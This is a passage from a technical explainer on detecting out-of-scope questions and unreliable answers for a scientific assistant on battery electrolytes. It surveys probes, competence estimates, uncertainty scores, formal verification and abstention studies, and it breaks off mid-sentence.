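A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a new list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. The hidden state of the last token can reflect the whole question, because it draws on all the tokens before it. A probe is a small classifier that takes one of these states as input.

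Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, use a logistic probe, which calculates

S(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(wᵀz + b)))

where z is the last token's hidden state, and the probe learns the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples. The score lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for questions that look OOD. If wᵀz + b is 1.5, for example, the score is 0.82.

The choice of layer matters because a distinction that is clear in the middle of the model may be harder to read near the end. SCOPE chooses the layer as follows:

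1. Divide the in-scope texts into 70% for training, 10% for setting the threshold and 20% for the final test.
2. Divide a development set of OOD texts into 70% for training and 30% for comparing layers.
3. Train a separate probe on each layer and calculate its AUROC on the development data.
4. Keep the best layer and fix it before looking at any test data.

The method then sets a threshold that limits how many in-scope questions it rejects and runs a sequential test on the rejections. The probe adds about 1.5% to the time the model takes to read a question.

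The table gives AUROC on Llama 2 7B. The last column uses the probability of the model's top choice, the signal that Hendrycks and Gimpel tested on classifiers.

| In-distribution texts | SCOPE's probe | Mahalanobis distance | Top-choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.636 |
| Online discussion posts | 0.986 | 1.000 | 0.799 |
| Banking requests to a virtual assistant | 1.000 | 0.799 | 0.890 |
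| Travel requests to a virtual assistant | 1.000 | 0.861 | 0.912 |
| Some kinds of customer question to a bank (Banking77) | 0.958 | 0.671 | 0.468 |

Banking77 is the closest of these to the sodium question. FPR95 on it was 0.18 for the probe and 0.83 for Mahalanobis distance.

The comparison gives the probe an advantage, because it learned from labelled OOD examples, while Mahalanobis distance needs only in-scope ones. A second experiment in the same paper, with 38 kinds of Banking77 question in scope and 39 out of scope, gave a very different result. A logistic probe had an AUROC of 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, while Mahalanobis distance reached 0.70. At a threshold meant to reject about 5% of in-scope questions, the probe rejected only 4% of OOD ones. These results suggest that a probe can reach 0.958, but that a builder should not expect it to.

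A probe may also learn to recognise only the kind of OOD text it was trained on. In one test, the in-scope texts were discussion posts, the OOD training examples were short factual questions, and the OOD test items were sentence pairs from another task. AUROC averaged 0.75 but varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.19.

None of SCOPE's tests used scientific questions. A reasonable trial for the electrolyte assistant would be to train the probe on questions about sodium batteries and supercapacitors, then test it on questions about fuel-cell membranes. If the probe flags the fuel-cell questions, it has probably learned something about where the assistant's scope ends, but if it flags only more sodium questions, it may just be recognising that topic.

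### The paraphrase test

SCOPE also includes 500 paraphrases of in-scope banking questions, written by the language model Qwen2.5 14B. The customers' requests stayed the same, so a useful gate should let the paraphrases through.

| Score, all on the same hidden layer | Paraphrases rejected |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 100% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 73% |
| Logistic probe | 13% |

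The change in wording therefore affected the distances much more than it affected the probe. This is a strong argument for a probe, since chemists will phrase the same question in many ways. But the probe's 13% rejection rate is still more than double the roughly 5% that the threshold allows for ordinary in-scope questions.

Qwen's writing style may have affected the distances, which is another reason to have the same model rewrite both halves of a test set.

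### The model's estimate that it knows the answer

A perfect scope detector would still accept the question about the made-up additive. To predict competence, a probe must be trained on questions labeled by whether the model answers them correctly, rather than by topic. AUROC is then the probability that a random question the model gets right scores higher than a random one it gets wrong.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. For each training question, the model wrote 30 answers with some randomness in its choice of words. The target was the share of answers that were right, so 20 right answers gave a target of 67%. The researchers added a small output to the model and trained the whole model to predict the target from the question alone.

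The largest model had 52 billion parameters. The table compares a version trained on trivia alone with one trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python programming. Neither was trained on the school mathematics problems.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
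| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The estimate partly carried over to new tasks, but training on the task itself usually helped a lot. Calibration carried over less well. An estimate is calibrated if, for example, the model answers correctly 70% of the time when the estimate is 70%. The model trained on trivia was well calibrated on trivia, but its estimates were mostly too low on other tasks, and on story completion nearly all of them were low. A threshold chosen on one subject could therefore reject far too many questions on another.

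P(IK) also responds to documents, so it could be useful in a retrieval system. The model estimated an 18% chance that it knew which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. The estimate rose to 78% when an encyclopaedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, although training had used only questions without documents. The electrolyte assistant could calculate the estimate after retrieving passages and before writing an answer. But it would need another check on the passages themselves, because wrong hints partly misled the model in tests on mathematics problems.

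P(IK) partly measures how hard a question is for any model. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability but different training data on questions that only one of them got right. Each model's average P(IK) was only about 6 percentage points higher on the questions it got right than on those the other model got right.

### A cheaper version for open models

Training the whole model may be unnecessary. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) left six open-weight models unchanged and recorded the hidden state after the last token of each question. They averaged the states separately for questions the model went on to answer correctly and for those it got wrong, then subtracted the second average from the first to get a direction, w = μ_right − μ_wrong. A new question scores higher the further its state lies along w.

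The table gives AUROC for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, with the direction learned only from trivia. The two alternatives are a classifier trained on question embeddings from a separate model and asking Llama for its confidence as a percentage.

| Test questions | Direction in the hidden state | Classifier on embeddings | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.580 |
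| Years of birth | 0.708 | 0.583 | 0.594 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.880 | 0.672 | 0.694 |
| Olympic medals | 0.770 | 0.568 | 0.665 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.835 | 0.449 | 0.913 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.499 | 0.573 | 0.598 |

On other kinds of factual question, the direction clearly beat both alternatives. This is good evidence that hidden states contain information about competence that a text embedding lacks. The direction failed on the school problems, which take several steps, and adding more trivia questions didn't help. If the same is true in chemistry, the direction might work for "what is the melting point of this salt?" and fail for a question that requires calculating a concentration.

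The method worked reasonably well with 160 labeled questions, and 2,560 were enough to match the result from about 48,500. When a model answered "I don't know" without being asked to, the question usually had a very low score, so the direction also seems to track the model's tendency to decline. Some wrong answers with high scores were near misses, such as a birth year off by one. A chemist might accept a similar error in a concentration, but a gate based on this score would not flag it.

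A probe can also work on longer tasks, such as programming, if its training examples come from those tasks. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model's first attempt at a program would pass its tests. Its AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Detecting the made-up additive requires a narrower signal of whether the model recognises a name. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) looked for one with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features became active when the model recognised an entity and others when it didn't. Changing the strength of these features could make the model refuse a question about a known entity, or invent facts about an unknown one that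 it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to decline questions by default. Features that lead to "I can't answer" are active whenever a user asks something, and features for a familiar name suppress them. The model says that Michael Jordan plays basketball but declines to name a sport for Michael Batkin, whom it has no information about. Artificially activating the features for familiar names makes it pick a sport for Batkin too.

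This mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but lacks the fact being asked for. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that Karpathy did not write. His name had partly suppressed the features for declining to answer. Vinylene carbonate could cause the same problem, because its name surely appears many times in the training data, but its effect in an unusual solvent may not appear at all.

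Two studies from July 2026 tested familiarity signals on Polish names. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) used a probe to decide, before generation, whether a model should answer from memory, retrieve or abstain. The probe separated real from invented entities with an AUROC of 0.859 to 0.934 on each model's 320 test entities, a quarter of which were invented. Its AUROC was at least 0.14 higher than that of the best of several alternatives, including one that compares five sampled answers. But a classifier given only the spelling of the name reached up to 0.786, so some of the probe's success could come from unusual spellings.

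*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) compares well-known names with obscure ones that are also real, which helps to separate the effect of familiarity from that of spelling. A measure of how the model's internal activity is spread out distinguished these two groups with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00, but it distinguished obscure real names from invented ones with an AUROC of only 0.70 to 0.82. A gate based on familiarity would therefore probably block questions about many real but obscure additives along with those about invented ones. Sending both to a database search would be better than refusing them.

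Signals that depend on a name's spelling are a particular worry in chemistry. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) lists six signals inside a model that distinguish real names from invented ones, including a single neuron, a single feature and the size of the name's input embedding. The embedding exists before the model has processed anything, and it tends to be smaller for unknown names. An invented surname may contain rare fragments that reveal it as invented, but "fluoroxaline carbonate" is built partly from fragments found in thousands of real compounds. The two Polish studies don't settle how well these signals would work on such a name, but the builder can test this on the 50 invented additives and their real partners.

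### Do the signals carry over to new subjects?

The largest test of this question used probes applied to the tokens of a finished answer, so it is only indirect evidence about gates. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar data. They measured the prediction-rejection ratio, which shows how much average answer quality improves as one discards the most doubtful answers. The ratio is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for a random one.

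The table gives results for one of the stronger probes, which reads a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The short answers are to science exam, trivia and conversational questions. The long texts are news summaries and answers to PubMedQA questions.

| Training data for the probe | Short answers | Long texts |
|---|---|---|
| The same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| A mixture of other datasets | 0.46 | 0.03 |
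| One dataset from a different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| No probe, only the probability of the answer | 0.57 | −0.01 |

On short answers, the probe beat the plain probability of the answer only when it was trained and tested on the same dataset. On long texts, it did little better than chance whenever the test data differed from the training data. Part of that failure came from how the long texts were graded. When a language model graded them instead, the result for the mixture of datasets rose from 0.03 to 0.14.

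The information is still present on new data, because a probe trained on each dataset separately still works. But hidden states relate to correctness differently there, so the old weights no longer fit. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) also found that the features that work best on familiar data differ from those that transfer best. Its results were more encouraging for long texts, where probes trained on short answers kept a useful part of their signal.

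A builder should therefore expect to train a competence probe on graded answers about electrolytes, since answers to trivia questions are a poor substitute. Judging by the results on trivia, a few hundred graded answers may be enough for a first trial.

### What each signal needs

Most of these methods need the model's hidden states, which companies that sell access to closed models generally don't provide. A workaround is to train an open model to predict when the closed one will be right. An experiment by Kadavath and colleagues suggests this could work. They trained two models to predict when one of them would be right. The model predicting its own successes reached an AUROC of 0.872, and the other reached 0.846. The two models were very similar, however, and the gap could be wider between a small open model and a large closed one.

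| Signal | What it indicates | Access | Labelled data | Computation for each question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio on the question | Scope | Token probabilities from a base model and its fine-tuned copy | None, but fine-tuning needs in-scope text | One pass through each model |
| SCOPE's probe | Scope | Hidden states | In-scope and OOD questions | One pass, which the answer needs anyway, and a small calculation |
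| P(IK) | Competence | Weights that the builder can train | Questions with known answers, and 30 graded attempts at each | One pass through the specially trained model |
| Direction between right and wrong answers | Competence | Hidden states | One graded answer to each of at least 160 questions | One pass and a small calculation |
| Known-entity features | Familiarity of a name | Hidden states and a sparse autoencoder for that model | Examples of known and unknown names | One pass, plus the autoencoder |

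## Checking the answer for signs of unfamiliar ground

Some questions look ordinary and pass the gate, but the assistant answers them badly. The builder can catch these only by examining the answers. Some checks flag answers that are unusual or that change from one attempt to the next, while others test whether the answer is right.

### Perplexity and distance

Ren and colleagues (2023) scored both the input and the output of a summarisation model and a translation model. Each model had an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. They averaged the encoder's final hidden states to get an embedding of the input, and the decoder's to get an embedding of the output.

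The researchers then calculated a relative Mahalanobis distance for each embedding. For the summariser's output, the reference was a set of good summaries of BBC articles, and the background was the model's own summaries of general web pages. A summary scored high if it looked more like the model's summaries of web pages than like the good summaries.

A simpler score is perplexity, which measures how improbable the model found its own words:

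perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ))

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, and p(yₜ) is the probability the model assigned to token t, given the input and the earlier tokens. For example, an answer with three tokens of probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if the model had picked each token from four equally likely options.

Perplexity doesn't always rise on unfamiliar material. The table gives the AUROC of both scores for the summariser trained on BBC articles.

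| Score on the summary | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 news publications | Reddit stories | Casual dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Relative distance | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

The 0.424 means the model tended to be more confident about articles from CNN and the Daily Mail than about the BBC articles it had trained on. Stock phrases may be part of the reason. In a sentence like "All images are copyrighted", each word is easy to predict from the last, so perplexity can be low even though the summary is useless. The distance score can still flag it because it differs from good summaries.

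For the translation model, none of the scores worked for detecting legal texts as OOD (AUROC 0.355 to 0.511). These texts shared more of their vocabulary with the training data than any other test set did. The model's translations of them were also among its best, so accepting them was the right decision.

Ren and colleagues therefore also tested how well each score predicts quality. People rated 100 summaries from each of four collections from 1 to 5. The table shows Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree. τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

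| Score | BBC articles only | All four collections |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative distance of the summary | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Both, added as percentile ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 |

Perplexity helped find the bad summaries of familiar articles, where distance was almost useless. On casual dialogues, perplexity's τ fell to 0.068. Distance was more useful across the four collections because it separated familiar from unfamiliar material, which the model summarised worse.

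Converting the two scores to percentile ranks puts them on the same scale, so they can be added. If an answer about sodium salts has a higher perplexity than 40% of answers and a greater distance than 95% of them, its combined score is 135. On translation, the combined score raised τ from 0.286 for perplexity alone to 0.361. COMET, a separate model trained on human ratings of translations, did slightly worse, at 0.336.

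These correlations are still modest. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.415 means the score orders about 71% of pairs correctly. Both models also had a narrow task and a known training set. The electrolyte assistant has neither, so its builder would need to use a collection of chemist-approved answers as the reference.

### Agreement between repeated answers

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Most language models choose each word partly at random, so a model that has no firm basis for an answer may give a different one each time. The simplest version, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers differ, reduced errors in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses more answers and measures how much they disagree:

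1. Sample several answers, such as ten.
2. Group them by meaning. A common rule puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, and a second language model can judge this.
3. Estimate the probability p(c) of each group c. The simplest estimate is the group's share of the answers.
4. Calculate the entropy:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Suppose a chemist asks how much vinylene carbonate to add to a certain electrolyte. Of ten answers, six say 2% by weight, three say 5% and one says 10%. The semantic entropy is

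−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

If all ten answers are 2%, the entropy is 0. If the answers are ten different percentages, it is ln 10, or 2.30. Grouping answers by meaning matters because ten differently worded answers that all mean 2% would also score 2.30 if the program compared only the wording.

Scientific answers need extra rules for grouping. A program should treat 0.1 mol/L and 100 mmol/L as the same answer, and a chemist has to decide whether 2.0% and 2.1% are close enough to count as the same. High entropy doesn't indicate a problem when a question has many right answers, such as "Name a solvent that stays liquid at −40 °C."

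A bigger limitation is that the entropy is 0 when a model makes the same mistake every time. When asked about fluoroxaline carbonate, the assistant might answer 2% all ten times because 2% is a typical amount for an additive. If it retrieves a passage with a misprint, it might copy the misprint into all ten answers.

A formula in the survey by Kang and colleagues helps to explain this. It considers all the models that are plausible given the training data:

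total uncertainty = average uncertainty within each model + disagreement between models

The first term is aleatoric uncertainty and the second is epistemic. Suppose two models are equally plausible. If each outputs 2% half the time and 5% half the time, the total is ln 2, or 0.69, and all of it is aleatoric. If one always outputs 2% and the other always outputs 5%, the total is still 0.69, but all of it is epistemic. In the second case, sampling from only one model would give an entropy of 0.

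The builder can therefore catch some consistent errors by comparing answers from models trained by different companies. But those models have probably learned from many of the same papers, so they may share mistakes.

### How well uncertainty tracks hallucinations

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 ways of scoring a model's uncertainty, including semantic entropy. They used three open-weight models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and four tasks:

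- answering from supplied text, where human annotators had marked any statement that the text didn't support
- answering short factual questions
- writing long factual answers
- responding to questions about things that don't exist, where the model should reject the premise

The link between uncertainty and hallucination was often weak and depended heavily on the task. Every family of uncertainty scores did better than chance on average for short factual questions, but most were close to chance for answers from supplied text. This is discouraging for the electrolyte assistant, which mainly answers from supplied text.

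A score that did well on one task often did badly on another. For the same model, rankings of the scores on two different tasks had a Kendall's τ of only about 0.1. For the same task, rankings from different models had a τ of about 0.7 for short and long factual answers, but only about 0.3 for the other two tasks. A builder therefore has to test candidate scores on the questions the assistant receives rather than rely on a general ranking.

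Mahalanobis distance and its relative version were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. The two studies looked for different faults, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Ren and colleagues. In their study, the summariser often produced visibly odd text when given unfamiliar articles. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a hallucinated answer comes from the same model as a sound one and need not look unusual.

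An uncertainty score can also appear to work because it tracks answer length. For Llama 2 13B answering from supplied text, the number of tokens predicted unsupported statements better than any other signal, with an AUROC of 0.75. Of the shortest fifth of its answers, 27% contained an unsupported statement, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. Longer answers contain more statements, so they have more chances to include an unsupported one. Within each fifth, length was barely better than chance at predicting which answers contained one. Before committing to ten samples per question, the builder should check that the resulting score beats a simple word count.

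Two scores combined good average results with fairly stable rankings. One, claim-conditioned probability, checks whether the words the model nearly chose would have changed the meaning. If the assistant wrote "about 2%", replacing "about" with "roughly" wouldn't change the meaning, but replacing "2%" with "5%" would. The other, CocoaMSP, combines the probability of the whole answer with the disagreement between samples. The answer's probability alone also did well on average and needs no extra samples. All three scores need token probabilities, which not every company provides.

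The three models date from 2023 because the researchers wanted answers that human annotators had already marked. Newer models may be better or worse at signalling their errors, and Agnimo and colleagues suggest testing larger, more recent models next.

### Scoring the question and the prediction together

An input distance considers only the question, and perplexity considers only the answer given the question. Raonic, Mishra and Lanthaler (2026), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, estimate how likely the two are as a pair. They designed the method for scientific regression, where a model predicts numbers, as in weather forecasting or fluid dynamics. If x is the input and ŷ is the prediction, then

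p(x, ŷ) = p(x) × p(ŷ given x)

The joint likelihood is low if the input is unusual or if the prediction is unusual for that input. For example, 10 millisiemens per centimetre (mS/cm) is an ordinary conductivity for a lithium electrolyte at room temperature, and a study of cold-weather batteries might well include −40 °C. A prediction of 10 mS/cm at −40 °C should still have a low joint likelihood, because conductivity falls steeply in the cold.

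A diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data in small steps, estimates the likelihood. Raonic and colleagues tested this estimate on solutions to physics equations, satellite images and brain-tumour scans, and found that the likelihood correlated strongly with the size of the error. The score therefore comes closer to measuring competence than a distance computed from the input alone.

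Applying the same idea to text would require a large set of questions with correct answers, because a model trained on wrong answers will score similar errors as normal. The score would have to ignore differences in wording and length but react to small changes that matter, such as 2% becoming 20%. That change alters only one or two tokens in an answer of perhaps fifty, and an unusual turn of phrase could easily affect the likelihood more.

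The closest method for text is the likelihood ratio that Zhang and colleagues applied to a question and its answer together. They tested whether it could recognise a different subject, but not whether it tracked errors. Before relying on a joint score, the builder would have to check it against a few hundred graded answers.

For numerical questions, a program could extract the salt, solvent, concentration, temperature and conductivity from each answer, then compare the set of values with measurements in the collection. This would turn part of the problem back into regression, but it would not help with questions about how an additive works.

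### Checks on whether the answer is right

None of these scores tests an answer directly, but in science a program can verify properties of some answers, whether or not the question or the answer looks familiar.

| Check | An answer that fails | An error that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Units | A conductivity in mS/cm² instead of mS/cm | A wrong value in the right unit |
| Physical bounds | A mixture whose ingredients add up to 108% | A wrong value within the possible range |
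| Chemical validity | A neutral molecule in which a carbon atom has five bonds | A structure that is possible on paper but that nobody can make |
| Existence of references | A paper with no record in any index | A real paper that doesn't contain the claim |
| Recalculation | An arithmetic mistake | Correct arithmetic with the wrong formula |
| Formal proof | A step that doesn't follow | A valid proof of a different statement |

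Recalculation is especially useful for quantities with a simple formula. Graphite holds at most about one lithium ion for every six carbon atoms, which together weigh 72.07 grams per mole. One mole of lithium ions carries 96,485 coulombs, and a milliampere-hour is 3.6 coulombs. The theoretical capacity is therefore

96,485 / (3.6 × 72.07) = 372 milliampere-hours per gram

If the assistant gives 744, it has made a mistake. But the program would also return 372 for an electrode that contains silicon, which stores much more lithium, so something has to check that the formula fits the material. A language model can write the code for an unusual calculation, but the code may contain the same wrong assumption as the model's answer. It is safer for a chemist to write and test the code for common quantities.

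Checking chemical validity has similar limits. Standard chemistry software can quickly count the bonds in a proposed structure, but for fluoroxaline carbonate we have only a name. The program would first have to convert the name to a structure or find it in a database. If it can do neither, the assistant should say that it found no record of the compound, not that the compound is impossible, since chemists keep making new ones.

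Models invent references, as the HalluHard results showed, so the program should look for the cited paper's own record and match the authors, journal and year. Finding the title in another paper's reference list is not enough, because invented references also appear in published papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references* (2026) describes an audit by Maxim Topaz and colleagues of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. About one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023.

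An answer may also cite a real paper that has been retracted. An article in the AI Incident Database describes a test in which researchers asked GPT-4o questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. The answers cited retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. GPT-4o is an old model, but a newer one could make the same mistake if it has no information about a retraction. The builder can avoid this by checking the collection against a list of retractions at every update.

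### Formal proof and the 722 manuscripts

Formal proof is the strictest of these checks. In the proof-checking language Lean, a theorem and its proof are written as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages because a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

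On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results, but only some of the results had gone through such a check. According to OpenAI's notes, as cited in *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), about 42% of the main results had Lean formalisations. In *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, published in November, the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, put the share of papers with proof code at about 45%. For an earlier set of results, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes a Lean certificate for every argument.

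The day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch reported that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some to repair proofs or correct statements. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the sign error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

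It is unclear whether the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. A complete Lean proof of the right statement could not have contained the sign error, and OpenAI could have used it to replace the faulty argument. So the flawed manuscript probably had no code, code for only part of the argument, or code for a different statement. In Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the mathematician Alex Townsend says that OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean verification first, which is consistent with the flawed manuscript having no code but does not prove it.

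The manuscripts' familiarity would have been a poor guide to which ones were wrong. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who found one paper so unintelligible that a journal should have rejected it. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol called one result "a serious hallucination". Neither comment identifies an error. A new proof may look strange because nobody has written one like it before. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that most of the results would probably turn out to be right or fixable.

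With Lean code, people also have to check whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper. Suppose a paper makes a sign error and claims that (a − b)² = a² + 2ab + b². With a = 3 and b = 1, the two sides are 4 and 16, so Lean would reject any proof of the claim. But if someone types (a + b)² on the left by mistake, the statement becomes true and the proof passes, even though the paper is still wrong.

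Mismatches like this are common enough to matter:

- *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that turns research papers into Lean code. Experts found that 473 of 494 items matched the source, so 21 did not, even though the code compiled. The researchers then repaired them.
- For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people wrote and reviewed 50 formal statements from a leading journal. AI models then found mistakes in 11 of them. In 7 other cases, the published paper had left out an assumption that the theorem needed.
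- One manuscript in OpenAI's October release requires a two-dimensional object, but its Lean version omits that condition. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own documentation acknowledges the omission.

A mismatch between a paper and its formal proof doesn't necessarily mean the result is false. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem differs from the paper. Hansen still thinks the code reflects a real solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

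Checking the statement takes far less work than checking the proof. The main theorem of one Lean project on Brownian motion, the random movement of small particles, rests on 227 definitions and results. *LeanReviewBench* reports that a program picked out 14 of these for semantic review. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released in November, was 17 million lines long. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community ran it through several independent checkers within a day and certified both the statement and the proof.

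Few answers to questions about electrolytes can be proved. Some can be recalculated, but the calculation may not match the question. If a chemist asks about propylene carbonate and the program looks up the density of ethylene carbonate, the answer will be wrong even though the arithmetic is correct. The assistant should therefore show the compound, formula and input values next to the result so the chemist can compare them with the question.

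## Checking whether the evidence supports an answer

Suppose a chemist asks whether vinylene carbonate improves cycle life at −20 °C, and the assistant retrieves three papers on vinylene carbonate that never mention low temperatures. The passages look relevant but don't contain the answer. A gate that measures the question's distance from the collection would let it through because it is on topic, and the assistant might then write a plausible answer that the passages don't support. To catch this, the builder needs a check that compares the question or the answer with the passages.

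### Taking the evidence away

Researchers can test whether a model detects missing evidence by removing the passage that contains the answer. Wen, Howe and Wang (2024) did this in *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations*, using six models and four question sets: SQuAD 2.0 (general knowledge), PubMedQA and BioASQ (biomedicine), and QASPER (computer science papers). Each model received the right passage, no passage, an unrelated passage, or the right passage followed by an unrelated one. The prompt included an instruction to reply "Unanswerable" when unsure.

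The table shows how often two of the models abstained on questions that the right passage answers. The ideal abstention rate in the last two columns is high but not always 100%, because a model may know an answer without any passage.

| Model | Questions | Right passage | No passage | Unrelated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | SQuAD 2.0 | 5% | 40% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | PubMedQA | 30% | 92% | 100% |
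| GPT-4o | BioASQ | 0% | 46% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | QASPER | 41% | 98% | 94% |
| Flan-T5 | SQuAD 2.0 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| Flan-T5 | PubMedQA | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| Flan-T5 | BioASQ | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Flan-T5 | QASPER | 13% | 78% | 68% |

An unrelated passage often led to more abstention than no passage, perhaps because it made the lack of evidence obvious. Adding an unrelated passage to the right one changed GPT-4o's abstention rate by less than 7 percentage points on every dataset but raised Llama 2's by 23 points on SQuAD 2.0.

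Unlike the other datasets, BioASQ has only yes-or-no questions. None of the six models abstained on it when given an unrelated passage, partly because the prompt also told them to answer such questions only with "yes" or "no". Without that instruction, Flan-T5 and Llama 2 abstained much more often.

Models also had a bias towards one answer. Without a passage, GPT-3.5 said "yes" to some BioASQ questions even after the researchers replaced a key word with its opposite, such as "decreased" in a question about a hormone in diabetes. With an unrelated passage, it mostly said "no". But abstaining would not always have been better, because about 90% of the BioASQ answers that Wen and colleagues sampled from GPT-3.5 without a passage were correct.

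These models are old, but a builder could easily write the same contradictory prompt today. The electrolyte assistant's prompt should allow "the papers don't say" as a third answer wherever it requires a yes or no.

### Questions that a document almost answers

A retrieval system rarely returns a completely unrelated passage. Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues (2024), in *ELOQ*, therefore built questions that closely resemble a document but that the document doesn't answer. They used 2,000 news articles, nearly all of them newer than the training data of the models they tested, so the models could not rely on memory. GPT-4o-mini processed each article in four steps:

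1. List the article's main claims.
2. Hide a third of the claims and guess what they said, without looking at the article. Do the same for the other two thirds, and repeat the whole process a few times.
3. Discard any guess that the article supports.
4. Turn each remaining guess into a question, and discard any question that the article answers.

Suppose an electrolyte paper reports that its cells contained 2% vinylene carbonate and kept 90% of their capacity after 500 cycles. If the second claim is hidden, the model might guess that the cells kept 85% of their capacity at 60 °C. The resulting question, "How much capacity did the cells keep at 60 °C?", fits the paper's topic, but the paper doesn't report the answer.

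Annotators checked 216 of the questions, including some answerable ones, and found that 95% had the right label. The best of five search methods ranked the source article first for 56% of the unanswerable questions and in the top ten for 85%. High similarity between a question and a passage is therefore weak evidence that the passage contains the answer.

The next table shows how often models recognised that the article did not answer the question.

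| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt with two examples | Prompt to reason step by step and say if there is no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 14% | 62% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 81% | 77% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 82% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, science articles only | 60% | 76% | 89% |

Science was the hardest topic for most of the models. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because scientific writing leaves more of its premises unstated. They attribute the large models' gains in the last column to reasoning, but that prompt also told the models to say when the document had no answer, which may account for much of the improvement. The table covers only unanswerable questions, so it doesn't show whether the better prompts also made the models refuse answerable ones.

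The researchers also trained a probe on the state of the model's last hidden layer after the model had processed the document and the question. With Llama 3.2 3B, the probe was about as accurate as asking the much larger Llama 3.1 70B directly. This comparison probably favours the probe, because it had trained on questions from the same generator. The researchers also gave the 70B model a slightly different task, which was to say whether the question mentioned people, places or other things missing from the document. A question can mention only things that appear in a paper and still have no answer there.

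The builder of the electrolyte assistant can run a similar test without writing new questions. For each of the 200 in-scope test questions, the builder hides every paper that contains the answer and lets the system retrieve the next-best passages, then counts how often the system still gives a definite answer. A chemist should check that the remaining papers don't contain the answer.

### Splitting a question into conditions

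Often a passage supports only part of an answer. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer: Abstention-Aware Scientific Reasoning*, describe a pipeline that checks the parts separately:

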